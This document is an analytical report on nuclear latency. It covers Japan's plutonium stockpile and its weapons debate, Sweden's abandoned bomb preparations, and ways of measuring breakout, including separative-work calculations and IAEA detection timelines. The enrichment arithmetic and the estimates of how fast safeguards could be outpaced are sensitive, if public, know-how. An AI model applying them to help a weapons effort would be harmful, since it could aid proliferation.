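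In February 1969 Japanese diplomats also hinted to West German colleagues in Hakone that Japan might acquire nuclear weapons. *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2010) reports that the Foreign Ministry effectively acknowledged this in 2010. In September 1969 Foreign Minister Kiichi Aichi told the Soviet premier that Japan could arm itself with nuclear weapons but that its people were firmly resolved not to, according to declassified papers reported by the Japan Times (2007). Aichi was resisting Soviet pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Japan's ability to build a weapon was already useful in diplomacy.

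These papers show that senior diplomats wanted the option and were willing to mention it abroad. But the Foreign Ministry did not build reactors or reprocessing plants, and nothing in the published record shows that the cabinet adopted the sentence as policy or that the energy agencies changed a plant because of it.

### Why the building went on

Hughes concludes that Japan never pursued hedging as a "coherent national strategy". Reprocessing was one of many policies to reduce dependence on imported energy, along with support for oil exploration and efficiency. This explains the program's beginnings well, but it explains Rokkasho today less well, because the breeder reactors that would have made plutonium valuable never became commercial. Without them, reprocessing has few benefits to justify its extra cost.

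Local bargains fill part of that gap. Aomori accepted used fuel from power stations all over Japan for reprocessing, on the understanding that it would not become a dump. A 1998 agreement commits the plant's operator to take steps, including removing the fuel, if reprocessing becomes too difficult. A government that canceled Rokkasho might therefore have to send the fuel back to power stations with little room for it. In June, the Associated Press reported that Japan was running out of storage space and had no viable plan for permanent disposal (*Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*, 2026). By then, the reactors restarted since the 2011 Fukushima accident had produced about 1,450 tons of used fuel (Tuoi Tre News, *1,450 tons of spent nuclear fuel newly generated in Japan*, 2026). Rokkasho would need nearly two years at full capacity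 to reprocess that fuel alone.

Institutional momentum is harder to document, but there is some evidence of it. When politicians called for a debate on nuclear weapons after North Korea's 2006 test, people in the nuclear industry called the idea irresponsible because it might disrupt plans for reprocessing. One would not expect them to put those plans ahead of weapons if the reprocessing plant existed for the sake of a bomb.

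Albessard argues instead that Japan cultivates its latency as a diplomatic lever, one that makes China and North Korea more cautious and pushes the United States to strengthen its guarantees. Some politicians have talked this way. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister who later became prime minister, said that Japan should keep its commercial reactors because they would let it make a warhead in a short time. Hughes gives an example of latency influencing the United States. After Foreign Minister Taro Aso called for a nuclear debate in October 2006, the American secretary of state came to Tokyo and reaffirmed the commitment to defend Japan. Aso then said that this had been the most important thing to obtain.

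The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Hughes mostly explains why Japan built the plants and Albessard how politicians use them. Hughes has the better case on why Japan built them. A government that wanted only the option to build weapons would need perhaps a hundred kilograms of good plutonium under its own control. It would have little reason to accumulate 44 tons of mediocre plutonium, keep more than three quarters of it in Europe, and let its main plant fall about two decades behind schedule, as Japan has.

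Japan's decisions also fit this reading. Its army and navy each worked on a bomb during the Second World War, but no later government is known to have decided to build one. Several decided against it, through the assurance to Johnson in 1965, the principles of 1967 and the ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976. Ratification was a real choice, as Japan had signed the treaty in 1970 and then waited six years. In August 1974, the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974) was still weighing a lower risk of nuclear war against the permanent privileges of the nuclear powers. Japanese officials told Hughes that Japan discarded the option of building a bomb when it ratified the treaty.

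Japan's capability grew through decisions about energy. Officials could approve the fuel-cycle plan, the enrichment plant, the reprocessing plants at Tokai and Rokkasho, and the contracts with Britain and France without deciding anything about a bomb. Tokai opened a year after Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan repeatedly decided against weapons while it went from having no separated plutonium to having tons of it, so a history of its weapons decisions alone would miss how the capability grew.

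### What holds Japan back

Analysts generally agree that the alliance with the United States is the main reason Japan has not built a bomb, and it is why Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger. But in 1994–95, planners at the Japan Defense Agency, now the defense ministry, concluded that Japan should not want a bomb even if the alliance had ended and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had collapsed. They reasoned that Japan is small and crowded and lives by trade, which depends on international stability. Their study was a discussion paper, not policy, but the agency's most senior civil servant had asked for it. If the planners meant what they wrote, losing American protection would make Japan reconsider building a bomb but would not necessarily lead it to build one.

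Safeguards make it difficult to divert plutonium secretly. Japan accepts the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and by one estimate inspections there once used as much as a third of the agency's budget. In June 2026 the agency again concluded that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful use. Japan's agreements with foreign suppliers also forbid it to use imported material for weapons. If Japan openly broke these agreements, it could lose the fuel for its reactors, so the energy ministry and the power companies would have strong reasons to object.

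Public support for nuclear weapons has stayed low. In Asahi Shimbun polls, 21 percent of people wanted them in 1968 and 16 percent in 1981. When a 1999 poll asked what Japan should do if the U.S. alliance dissolved or lost its meaning, only 7 percent said it should get nuclear weapons. In 1998, 4 percent of members of parliament were at least somewhat in favor of them.

Japanese law is a weaker barrier to nuclear weapons than it appears. Governments since 1957 have held that the constitution, which renounces war, permits nuclear weapons if they are the minimum needed for self-defense. Parliament could amend the Basic Law by its ordinary procedure. The three principles rest on a nonbinding 1971 parliamentary resolution, and Japan's leaders had already compromised the third one. A declassified American document reported by the Japan Times (2017) confirms that, shortly before the 1969 agreement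 to return Okinawa to Japan, they consented to nuclear weapons on the island while telling the public that none would go there.

Successive cabinets kept these barriers low, which Hughes regards as a kind of institutional hedging. This is arguably better evidence of intent than the plutonium, because energy policy could explain the plutonium but not why a prime minister would keep repeating that the constitution allows a bomb.

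### The debate since 2025

In December 2025 a senior official who advises Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security caused an uproar by saying, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear weapons. Sitting ministers rarely raise the subject, but in July 2026 Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi called it one that Japan "cannot avoid" (Johnson, 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, Japan Times).

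Takaichi had already objected, as a minister in 2022, to a sentence in the National Security Strategy that said Japan's adherence to the Three Non-Nuclear Principles would not change (nuclear-news, *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella*, 2026, reposted from The Diplomat). In August 2026 she said that Japan "maintains" the principles but would not say whether three security documents now under revision would reaffirm them. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party said on 23 November that it would finish the revision by the end of the year (Rahman, *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments*, 2026).

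The immediate issue is whether to relax the third principle and let American nuclear forces onto Japanese soil. An advisory panel to the foreign minister proposed a version of this in 2001, suggesting "2 1/2" principles that would have let American ships carrying nuclear weapons visit Japanese ports. Relaxing the rule might make a Japanese bomb less likely, if it gave Tokyo more confidence in American protection. In an Asahi poll in April 2026, 75 percent wanted to keep the principles and 21 percent wanted to revise them. The 21 percent matches the support for a Japanese bomb in 1968, but favoring revision is a milder position, since a person could want it only to admit American weapons.

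### What is missing, and how long it would take

Japan has plutonium, enrichment technology, reactors and powerful space rockets. As far as anyone outside its government can tell, it has no bomb design, no plant for turning plutonium into metal bomb cores, and no warhead. To build a missile force from its space rockets, it would need a warhead that survives re-entry, launchers that an enemy can't easily destroy, and trained crews. Japan also has nowhere obvious to test a bomb. According to the 1968 study, a plutonium bomb would take at least four experiments, and a treaty Japan had already joined confined nuclear tests to underground sites.

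Published estimates of the time Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon range from almost nothing to most of a decade. Based on how fast earlier nuclear powers had worked, the 1968 group estimated six years for a bomb and at least eight for missile guidance. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported an internal government estimate of three to five years for a prototype warhead. In 2016 Joe Biden, then the American vice president, said Japan could build a weapon "virtually overnight".

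Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a weapon differ partly because its capabilities have changed. Japan had no reprocessing plant in 1968 and now has tons of separated plutonium, which shortens the wait for material but does much less to speed up weapon design. Forecasters also define success differently. A crude device that might work takes much less work than a tested warhead on a missile, and a force that could survive a Chinese or Russian attack takes even more. The short estimates usually leave out politics too, assuming that the cabinet has agreed, the inspectors have left and the engineers are willing. The 1968 report predicted great difficulty in getting the necessary engineers to agree. Hughes adds that a serious program would take so long that it would still need support from several ministries and the nuclear industry well after parliament had changed the law.

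## Why did Sweden prepare for a bomb for two decades and then stop?

Sweden worked on the design of a bomb, while Japan accumulated plutonium. By the mid-1960s Sweden's defense scientists understood fairly well how to build one, but in two decades they had worked with less than a kilogram of plutonium. *Sweden and the Bomb*, by the historian Jonter (2001), gives the fullest account, based on the declassified archives of the Swedish National Defense Research Institute (FOA). Sweden's nuclear regulator paid for Jonter's research because it wanted to show international inspectors that the old weapons work was over.

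### A power program with room for a bomb

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Swedish military asked FOA what it knew about the atomic bomb. FOA's main task was to learn how to protect Sweden against such weapons, but from the start it also looked into making them. That December Gustaf Ljunggren, who ran its chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build power reactors and get plutonium as a by-product. This reversed the American order, in which nuclear power had been a by-product of building bombs.

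In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi (AE), to develop civilian nuclear power. The state owned four-sevenths of it and 24 Swedish firms owned the rest. Bergenäs notes that this made the Swedish effort a joint venture between government and business, whereas states usually run weapons programs alone. Under an agreement signed in December 1949, FOA took charge of research for defense and AE of research for industry. They promised to share results in confidence, and AE agreed to make its resources available to FOA in a serious military situation. According to Jonter (2010), *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945–1968*, if parliament had approved a bomb, AE would have handled every step up to weapons-grade plutonium, including the uranium, the reactors and a reprocessing plant, and FOA would have turned the plutonium into weapons.

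The plan relied on heavy-water reactors. Heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen, absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. Sweden had large deposits of low-grade uranium in its shale. It could therefore hope to fuel its reactors without an enrichment plant or American uranium, which came with a ban on military use. Such reactors can also make weapons-grade plutonium if operators change the fuel often, before unwanted isotopes build up.

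In 1954 AE started its first reactor, a small research reactor in a rock cavern under Stockholm. Two years later parliament backed a plan for five or six more, but AE completed only two heavy-water power stations: Ågesta, which heated a Stockholm suburb from 1963, and Marviken, which never went into operation. Jonter counts both as capable of making weapons-grade plutonium. That seems to overstate what Ågesta could do, because Jonter noted in a 2002 report on AE that Ågesta had no equipment for changing fuel while running, which he described as one of the conditions for making such plutonium.

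### Five studies and a plan for 100 weapons

FOA carried out five major studies of how Sweden could make nuclear weapons, in 1948, 1953, 1955, 1957 and 1965. In 1948 its scientists assumed that each bomb would need 36 to 72 kilograms of plutonium. They cut this estimate to between 8 and 15 kilograms in 1953 and to 6 in 1955, after the United States released previously secret data at a Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. By then they were considering a weapon that weighed only about 100 kilograms. The 1957 study added a detailed schedule for laboratories, staff and plutonium supply.

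The expected wait for a bomb shrank much less. In 1948 FOA thought it would take at least eight years. In 1955 it expected eight to ten, or perhaps two fewer with greater effort. In 1958 it hoped for a prototype in 1966, but in 1962 military planners expected the first weapon in 1972 because the civilian reactors were running late. In 1965 the estimate was five and a half years from a decision. Seventeen years of research had shortened the wait by only about a third. Researchers could work out how to design a bomb, but most of the remaining time was needed to build plants and obtain materials, which nobody had authorized.

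By the early 1960s the military was planning for 100 tactical nuclear weapons, relatively small ones meant mainly for use against an invading force. In 1962 a secret working group, the Nuclear Device Group, estimated that they would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the choice of reactor and on whether missiles and submarines would carry them as well as aircraft. The group calculated that the weapons would take between 2.7 and 5 percent of the defense budget, depending on how quickly Sweden built them.

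### How Erlander put off the decision

Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed a Swedish bomb. That year the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for one, and the political parties had to take sides. The Conservatives were in favor, while the governing Social Democrats were split. The head of the Social Democrats' women's federation, Inga Thorsson, led the opposition to the bomb. Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, had studied some physics at university and at first wanted Sweden to have nuclear weapons.

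*Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how Erlander avoided a vote that might have split his party. In February 1956 he told the party's board that Sweden did not yet know enough about the technology to decide, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Waiting would let opponents campaign and work for disarmament while supporters continued the technical preparations. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest, but the board agreed to postpone the decision until 1958.

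Swedes called this policy "freedom of action". Sweden would neither build a bomb nor give up the option to build one while it waited to see how technology and world politics developed.

By 1958 Erlander could no longer say that the scientists were unprepared, since they were confident that Sweden could build a bomb. FOA had drawn up two research programs. The device program would prepare for making weapons and needed 395 people and about 120 million kronor. The protection program would study how to defend the country against nuclear attack and needed 283 people and about 100 million kronor. The government recommended the protection program, and parliament approved it that July. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that it was too early for a final decision, and the Conservatives did not press for one.

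The government's bill ruled out research aimed directly at designing nuclear weapons. But a decision to build them would require reliable estimates of their requirements and cost, and FOA could hardly produce those without some of the excluded research. In December 1959, a Social Democratic committee that included both supporters and opponents of the bomb acknowledged this difficulty. It found that nobody could draw a precise line between protection and design research, recommended defining protection research more broadly, and concluded that parliament could wait until at least the mid-1960s to decide.

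### What "protection research" covered

In 1960 a government directive told FOA not to carry out research meant to produce "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons". That spring and summer AE delivered reports that FOA had asked for the previous year. They covered the production of weapons-grade plutonium in detail, including the costs and staffing of a Swedish plutonium factory. FOA also told the head of the army that a 15-centimeter gun could fire a nuclear shell weighing 40 kilograms, and gave the aircraft maker SAAB the outside dimensions of a 50-kiloton weapon for a possible missile.

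The public learned much of this in 1985, when the journalist Christer Larsson alleged in the magazine Ny Teknik that a small group of ministers, officers and scientists had deceived parliament and secretly built up a weapons program. The government ordered an inquiry, headed by Olof Forssberg, a lawyer at the defense department. He concluded in 1987 that FOA had always followed the rules and that parliament had accepted some design work.

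Jonter takes a position between them. He thinks Larsson exaggerated, because parliament never banned every kind of preparation and its defense committee could have asked to see the secret papers. He finds that FOA generally stayed within its limits but exceeded them on a few occasions between 1958 and 1962, above all with the plutonium studies. In his 2019 article, he describes protection research as, in effect, a cover for continuing the technical preparations.

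Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist, objects to this reading. He helped get the documents declassified and corrected technical misunderstandings in Jonter's first draft. Jonter acknowledges that Fröman disagreed with some of his conclusions, especially on protection research, but does not give Fröman's reasons. FOA can still be defended, because a country can't prepare for nuclear attack without knowing how nuclear weapons work. Jonter himself also suggests that FOA may have commissioned the studies on behalf of the Supreme Commander, whom the directive did not bind. That defense would clear FOA of breaking its instructions, but it would also make the instructions nearly pointless.

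The dispute is mostly about whether FOA had permission. Even Forssberg accepted that preserving Sweden's freedom to make nuclear weapons was an important secondary motive for the research until 1968. Ministers almost certainly knew, too. From the 1962–63 budget year, the government left the ban out of its directives. Jonter suspects it wanted to let the research continue without asking an increasingly hostile parliament to approve more. The physical work remained small. FOA learned to produce plutonium metal, the form suited to a bomb, but only about a gram at a time, and never used more than half a kilogram of plutonium at once.

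### Why the plans ended

Sweden's preparations effectively ended with the 1966 budget. In late 1965 the chief of the defense staff wanted FOA, the defense research institute, to move on to project planning, so that Sweden could build weapons sooner if it decided to. FOA asked for 6 million kronor, but the government granted 3 million, for other defense research. In 1968 parliament agreed that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, and the government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August.

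By then the public had turned against the bomb. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes supported building one and 36 percent opposed it. By 1965, 17 percent were in favor and 69 percent were opposed. Thorsson's federation had campaigned against the bomb, as had churches, unions and a network founded by 21 writers, academics and church leaders. Newspapers and magazines had published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957. In 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable, but he stayed out of the public argument and let the opponents make their case.

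Support among the officers was also weakening. The army and navy expected most of the money for nuclear weapons to go to the air force, while the air force feared it would have to give up a new fighter for the bomb. Military planners noticed that the Kennedy administration was relying less on nuclear weapons in its strategy. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research money.

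The United States made the original plan much harder to carry out. In the late 1950s it cut the price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors. These reactors use ordinary water, and it is harder to get weapons-grade plutonium from their used fuel. Buyers had to promise not to use American uranium for weapons. A Swedish study in 1959 found that domestic uranium would cost 70 percent more than American imports. Private companies wanted the cheaper fuel, and Sweden's first order for a commercial power reactor, in 1965, was for a light-water one. Marviken was now likely to start with American uranium too, which would have brought in American inspectors.

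Swedish scientists suspected that the low price was political. In January 1963 one of them, Jan Rydberg, put this to Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning to build a bomb. In 2001 Jonter left open whether the price was a deliberate strategy, but in 2019 he wrote that the United States had lowered it to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Whatever the purpose, Sweden's power program was bound to drift toward the cheaper fuel, because AE's owners included private firms and the program had to make commercial sense.

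That drift would not have ended the weapons option if Sweden had been willing to build a reactor for weapons alone. AE had advised in 1958, and found again in studies in 1960 and 1961, that this would be cheaper than using one reactor for both purposes. But a plutonium reactor could not have passed as part of the power program, so building one would have required politicians to decide about the bomb. The joint program's main advantage was arguably that it let them put off that decision, and cheap American fuel removed that advantage.

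The United States also influenced the officers. Sweden bought American missiles and built others under license, which gave Washington a way to discourage a Swedish bomb. In April 1960 the US National Security Council made it policy to discourage one. That year it also declared that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or United Nations response, if the Soviet bloc attacked it alone. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this, but he thinks Swedish commanders sensed the change and assumed that American nuclear weapons now protected them. The Polish research institute OSW (2026) says that Sweden secretly received American security assurances in the 1960s. Jonter's account rests on more archival work, though an informal assurance might have left no record. Either way, a belief in American protection would have made it easier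 for officers to give up the bomb.

Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, puts more weight on strategy and money. The Soviet Union had warned Sweden that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders concluded that a bomb would make Sweden a likelier target in a war between East and West. Cole also argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons together. The cost argument seems weaker given the Nuclear Device Group's estimate that the program would take at most 5 percent of the defense budget. The group's members favored the bomb and may have been optimistic, but even at twice the cost, the question would have been whether to fund the program ahead of other things. The air force's worry about its fighter suggests that officers saw it that way.

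Of these pressures, cheap fuel mattered most to industry, American weapons and assumed protection to the officers, and party division and public opinion to Erlander. Jonter thinks technological dependence on the United States probably changed the military's mind. He also finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skillful management, which is plausible but impossible to test. Erlander favored the bomb for much of the time he was putting off the decision, so he can't have planned the outcome from the start. Delay helped the bomb's opponents because public opinion, fuel prices and American policy all shifted in their favor over the following years. If there had been a serious crisis with the Soviet Union, the same delay might have helped the bomb's supporters instead.

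### What Sweden still lacked in 1968

Jonter concludes that by 1968 Sweden had a program capable of producing nuclear weapons "within a few years". Larsson had claimed that Sweden was only six months from its first bomb in 1965.

The six-month estimate is not credible, because Sweden had no reprocessing plant and so could not extract weapons-grade plutonium from its reactor fuel. AE had bought land for a plant on the west coast but never built one. In 1961, military planners expected construction to take about four years. The program also needed about 100 tons of heavy water that no foreign supplier had the right to inspect, and Sweden had about 50. The aircraft meant to carry the bombs needed further work. Swedish scientists could probably have made a single device fairly soon if they had been able to get enough plutonium elsewhere, but they had no other source.

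The estimate of "a few years" is reasonable but vague. In 2001 Jonter judged that Sweden could probably have produced its first weapon within two years of a decision. This is hard to reconcile with four years for the reprocessing plant, or with the military's own 1965 estimate of five and a half years from decision to production. A crash program might have been faster, since the official plan was for steady production of 100 weapons rather than one bomb as soon as possible. But Sweden's plans had slipped repeatedly, which is a reason to prefer the longer estimates.

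### A hedger, or a bomb program without approval?

Jonter has changed his view on whether Sweden had a nuclear weapons program. In 2001 he wrote that it could not be said to have had one, because no government or parliament had decided to make weapons. By 2010 he thought one could argue that it did, because it had built a uranium plant, a fuel factory and reactors with possible weapons production in mind. A discussion paper by Jonter, published in Japanese, refers to an ambitious weapons development program that Sweden began in the 1950s and later reversed. Cole also calls it a de facto weapons program. The facts in these accounts are much the same, so whether a researcher records Sweden as having had a program depends largely on how they define one.

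The case for calling Sweden's work a bomb program is strongest for the scientists and officers, many of whom wanted a bomb and were waiting for permission to build one. They chose a design, a number of weapons and the aircraft to carry them, and in 1962 the Nuclear Device Group recommended arming Swedish forces with nuclear weapons unless the world agreed to ban them.

The government, by contrast, openly refused to decide from 1956 and paid for research that kept both options open. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2013) describes a "double-track policy", in which Sweden worked for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons while preserving its own option in case the effort failed. This was deliberate hedging, with much better evidence than in Japan's case, and it fits Narang's classification of Sweden as a hard hedger. Since the government controlled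 the money and could refuse the next step, "hedger" is the better description of Sweden as a state from 1956 to 1966, even though many of the people doing the work hoped for more than an option.

Cole considers Sweden's renunciation more of a moratorium than a permanent ban, because the country kept the ability to make nuclear weapons. Stopping still took a political choice. For most of two decades, Sweden's capability had grown while its leaders put off deciding whether to build a bomb, much as Japan's grew through decisions about energy. But keeping the option open became more expensive once the power program turned to American fuel. The military calculated that it would need about 50 million kronor for construction work and for stocks of heavy water and uranium, just to keep freedom of action meaningful. Ministers had to pay more or give up the option, and they gave it up in the 1966 budget,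 two years before parliament formally rejected the bomb.

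## How is closeness to a bomb measured?

Estimates of how long Sweden or Japan would have needed to build a bomb differ by years. Much of the disagreement is about people and organizations, which are hard to measure, whereas the work needed to enrich uranium can be calculated with a formula.

### The arithmetic of enrichment

An enrichment plant splits the uranium it receives, called the feed, into a product with more uranium-235 and a leftover stream with less, called the tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They start from a value function, which assigns a number to each kilogram of uranium according to x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

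V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets closer to being purely one or the other. Physicists chose this form so that a given centrifuge adds the same amount of value in a year whatever the concentration of the uranium going into it. The work done is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in:

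SWU = (kg of product × V of product) + (kg of tails × V of tails) − (kg of feed × V of feed)

Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. Since no uranium-235 disappears, it needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or 218.25 kilograms of feed, and it leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails. The function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is:

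(1 × 1.758) + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

The same calculation gives the work done by each stage along the way, if the plant always leaves 0.3 percent in the tails.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium needed to make 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 137 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
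| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

A state can stay at civilian levels and still do most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb, because by 5 percent enrichment the plant has already removed more than nine-tenths of the material. The IAEA classes uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched, meaning it needs further enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it, but 90 percent of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 20 percent.

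Civilian enrichment plants also tend to be large. One big power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU a year. Enriching uranium to 90 percent for a bomb that uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 takes about 5,400 SWU. A country whose plant could fuel one such reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for more than 18 bombs a year.

The exact figures depend on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. Leaving 0.2 percent instead of 0.3 means that a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes more enrichment work, about 227 SWU, but less feed, 176 kilograms. A government in a hurry, with plenty of uranium, would leave more uranium-235 in the tails to reduce the work.

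### From kilograms to warning time

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must notice the loss. The IAEA defines the amount that matters as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out the possibility of someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, but they are not the minimum needed for a bomb. In 1955, Swedish scientists were already planning on 6 kilograms of plutonium per bomb.

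The International Atomic Energy Agency sets a timeliness goal, which is how soon inspectors should be able to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of nuclear material. The standard goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

These goals come from estimates of conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished bomb parts. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the estimates assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the processes (perhaps by making dummy parts from a substitute metal), and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. These assumptions are very pessimistic for Japan, which has no known bomb design or plant for making plutonium cores. The agency can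 accept a longer detection time where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The goals look lenient for a state that has prepared everything else. The agency estimates a conversion time of 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still find out too late.

Enrichment makes the problem worse, because it can turn material with a long deadline into material with a short one. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, far too small to fuel a power reactor, would need about 13 months to produce one significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium. It would need about 16 weeks if it started from 5 percent uranium, about five weeks from 20 percent, and nine days from 60 percent. A real plant would take somewhat longer, because its operators would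 have to rearrange the connections between centrifuges. The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium is of little use against a plant like this, and in practice inspectors visit enrichment plants much more often.

This also explains why the 2015 agreement with Iran limited its stock of uranium as well as its centrifuges. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of gas, which held only about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. To make enough for a bomb, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium and do nearly all the enrichment work.

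### Counting the plants

Breakout time is useful for assessing one country at one moment, but scholars comparing many countries over decades rarely have the data on stocks and capacities needed to calculate it. Fuhrmann and Tkach use a simpler indicator, which is whether a state has a plant that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium. They built their dataset partly to test whether latency protects a state from attack.

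They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, assuming that no country without one would manage to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They then searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources for each country. A plant needed at least two independent sources to enter the dataset, and most had five or more. They required five sources to conclude that a country had never tried to build a plant, and 38 of the 69 countries met that test.

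The dataset covers 241 plants in 31 countries and records the dates, size, technology and purpose of each. It includes any plant on which construction started. It counts two technologies at one site as two plants, and it also counts an operation as two plants if it moved, as Iran's enrichment work did from Tehran to Natanz. About 40 percent of the plants were laboratories, and the rest were divided evenly between pilot and commercial plants.

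Of the 31 countries, 22 (71 percent) had at least one plant with a military purpose. Fuhrmann and Tkach infer that those countries wanted, at least in part, to be able to make bombs. This may not be true of some of them, because a plant also counts as military if the armed forces merely helped build or run it. Japan's plants count as civilian because they were not part of a weapons program, though Fuhrmann and Tkach think Japan may have been hedging.

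Secrecy was almost as common. In 21 of the 31 countries, the government began work on at least one plant in secret, as far as open sources show. Some secret plants may be missing from the list, though Fuhrmann and Tkach think journalists have been fairly good at finding them. Help from another government was more common than either, with 27 countries receiving it.

Later counts are slightly higher. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016) lists 253 plants. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024), a talk about Fuhrmann's book of the same name, gives about 250 sites in 33 countries. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) reports 32 states with latency, but its wording leaves unclear whether that includes the ten that built weapons.

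The threshold for counting a state as latent matters more than whether the total is 31 or 33. Fuhrmann and Tkach include any state with one working plant, however small, and admit that this is a strong assumption. Yugoslavia qualifies even though its equipment could separate plutonium only on a laboratory scale. Lodgaard gives the breakdown in Fuhrmann's book: 13 countries reached only partial latency, 10 reached full latency without building weapons, and 10 built them. So 13 of the 23 countries that did not build weapons could not have produced enough material for a single bomb without building larger facilities. About 20 countries could make a bomb's worth of material, so the usual statement that about 30 have been able to build nuclear weapons is true only in a loose sense.

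### Why the older indices went wrong

Before this dataset, political scientists mostly measured a country's general industrial strength. Stephen Meyer's 1984 study used ten indicators, including steel, electricity, nitric acid and uranium deposits. Meyer used substitutes for things that were hard to observe. He counted a country as having enough nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years. He counted it as having enough explosives and electronics specialists if it either manufactured cars or both assembled cars and made radios and televisions.

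Meyer used this method and found 34 countries able to make nuclear weapons in 1982. Richard Stoll's update found 48 in 1992, but *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* points out that Stoll had dropped the requirement for uranium deposits, assuming that any country could buy uranium on the world market. In 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke removed three of the easier indicators and restored a uranium requirement, which a country could also meet with uranium it had acquired for a reactor.

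Jo and Gartzke's index produced some strange results. Fuhrmann and Tkach note that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela got the highest possible score for 2001, although none of them had a nuclear power plant or could make fissile material. Trinidad and Tobago, which had no research reactor, scored above North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a bomb five years later. North Korea lost points on chemical engineers, nitric acid and explosives specialists. South Africa also scored below the maximum, though it had built six nuclear weapons and still had several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

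These errors affected arguments about policy, because some scholars used the apparent spread of nuclear capability as evidence that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls had failed. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that the number of states with enrichment or reprocessing plants has been roughly constant since the early 1970s, and that the number of working plants peaked in 1987, at 99 in 22 countries. This removes much of the evidence that the treaty and export controls failed, though it doesn't prove that they worked.

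Sagan thinks the older indices confuse latency with self-sufficiency, meaning how far a country could eventually get without foreign help. Self-sufficiency is worth knowing about, but it has never determined which countries got the bomb, since every nuclear-armed state had some help from abroad. The same confusion appeared outside universities. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons if they could get the fissile material. Greenpeace later said ElBaradei had admitted that 35 to 40 countries could build a nuclear weapon in several months.

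Counting enrichment and reprocessing plants has the opposite weakness, because it ignores everything else a country has. Sweden today runs several power reactors but has neither kind of plant, so it gets the same score as a country with no nuclear industry. It could surely build one faster than most such countries.

Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, try to use both kinds of information. They object that earlier indices treat every indicator as equally informative and ignore measurement error. Their model comes from item response theory, a method for scoring exams. An examiner can't observe a student's ability directly but can estimate it from the answers, giving more weight to the questions that best separate strong students from weak ones. Smith and Spaniel treat a country's nuclear proficiency as the hidden ability and its activities as the answers. A country that enriches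 uranium should therefore score well above one that only makes nitric acid. The model also estimates how uncertain each score is, so other researchers can account for that uncertainty when they use the scores.

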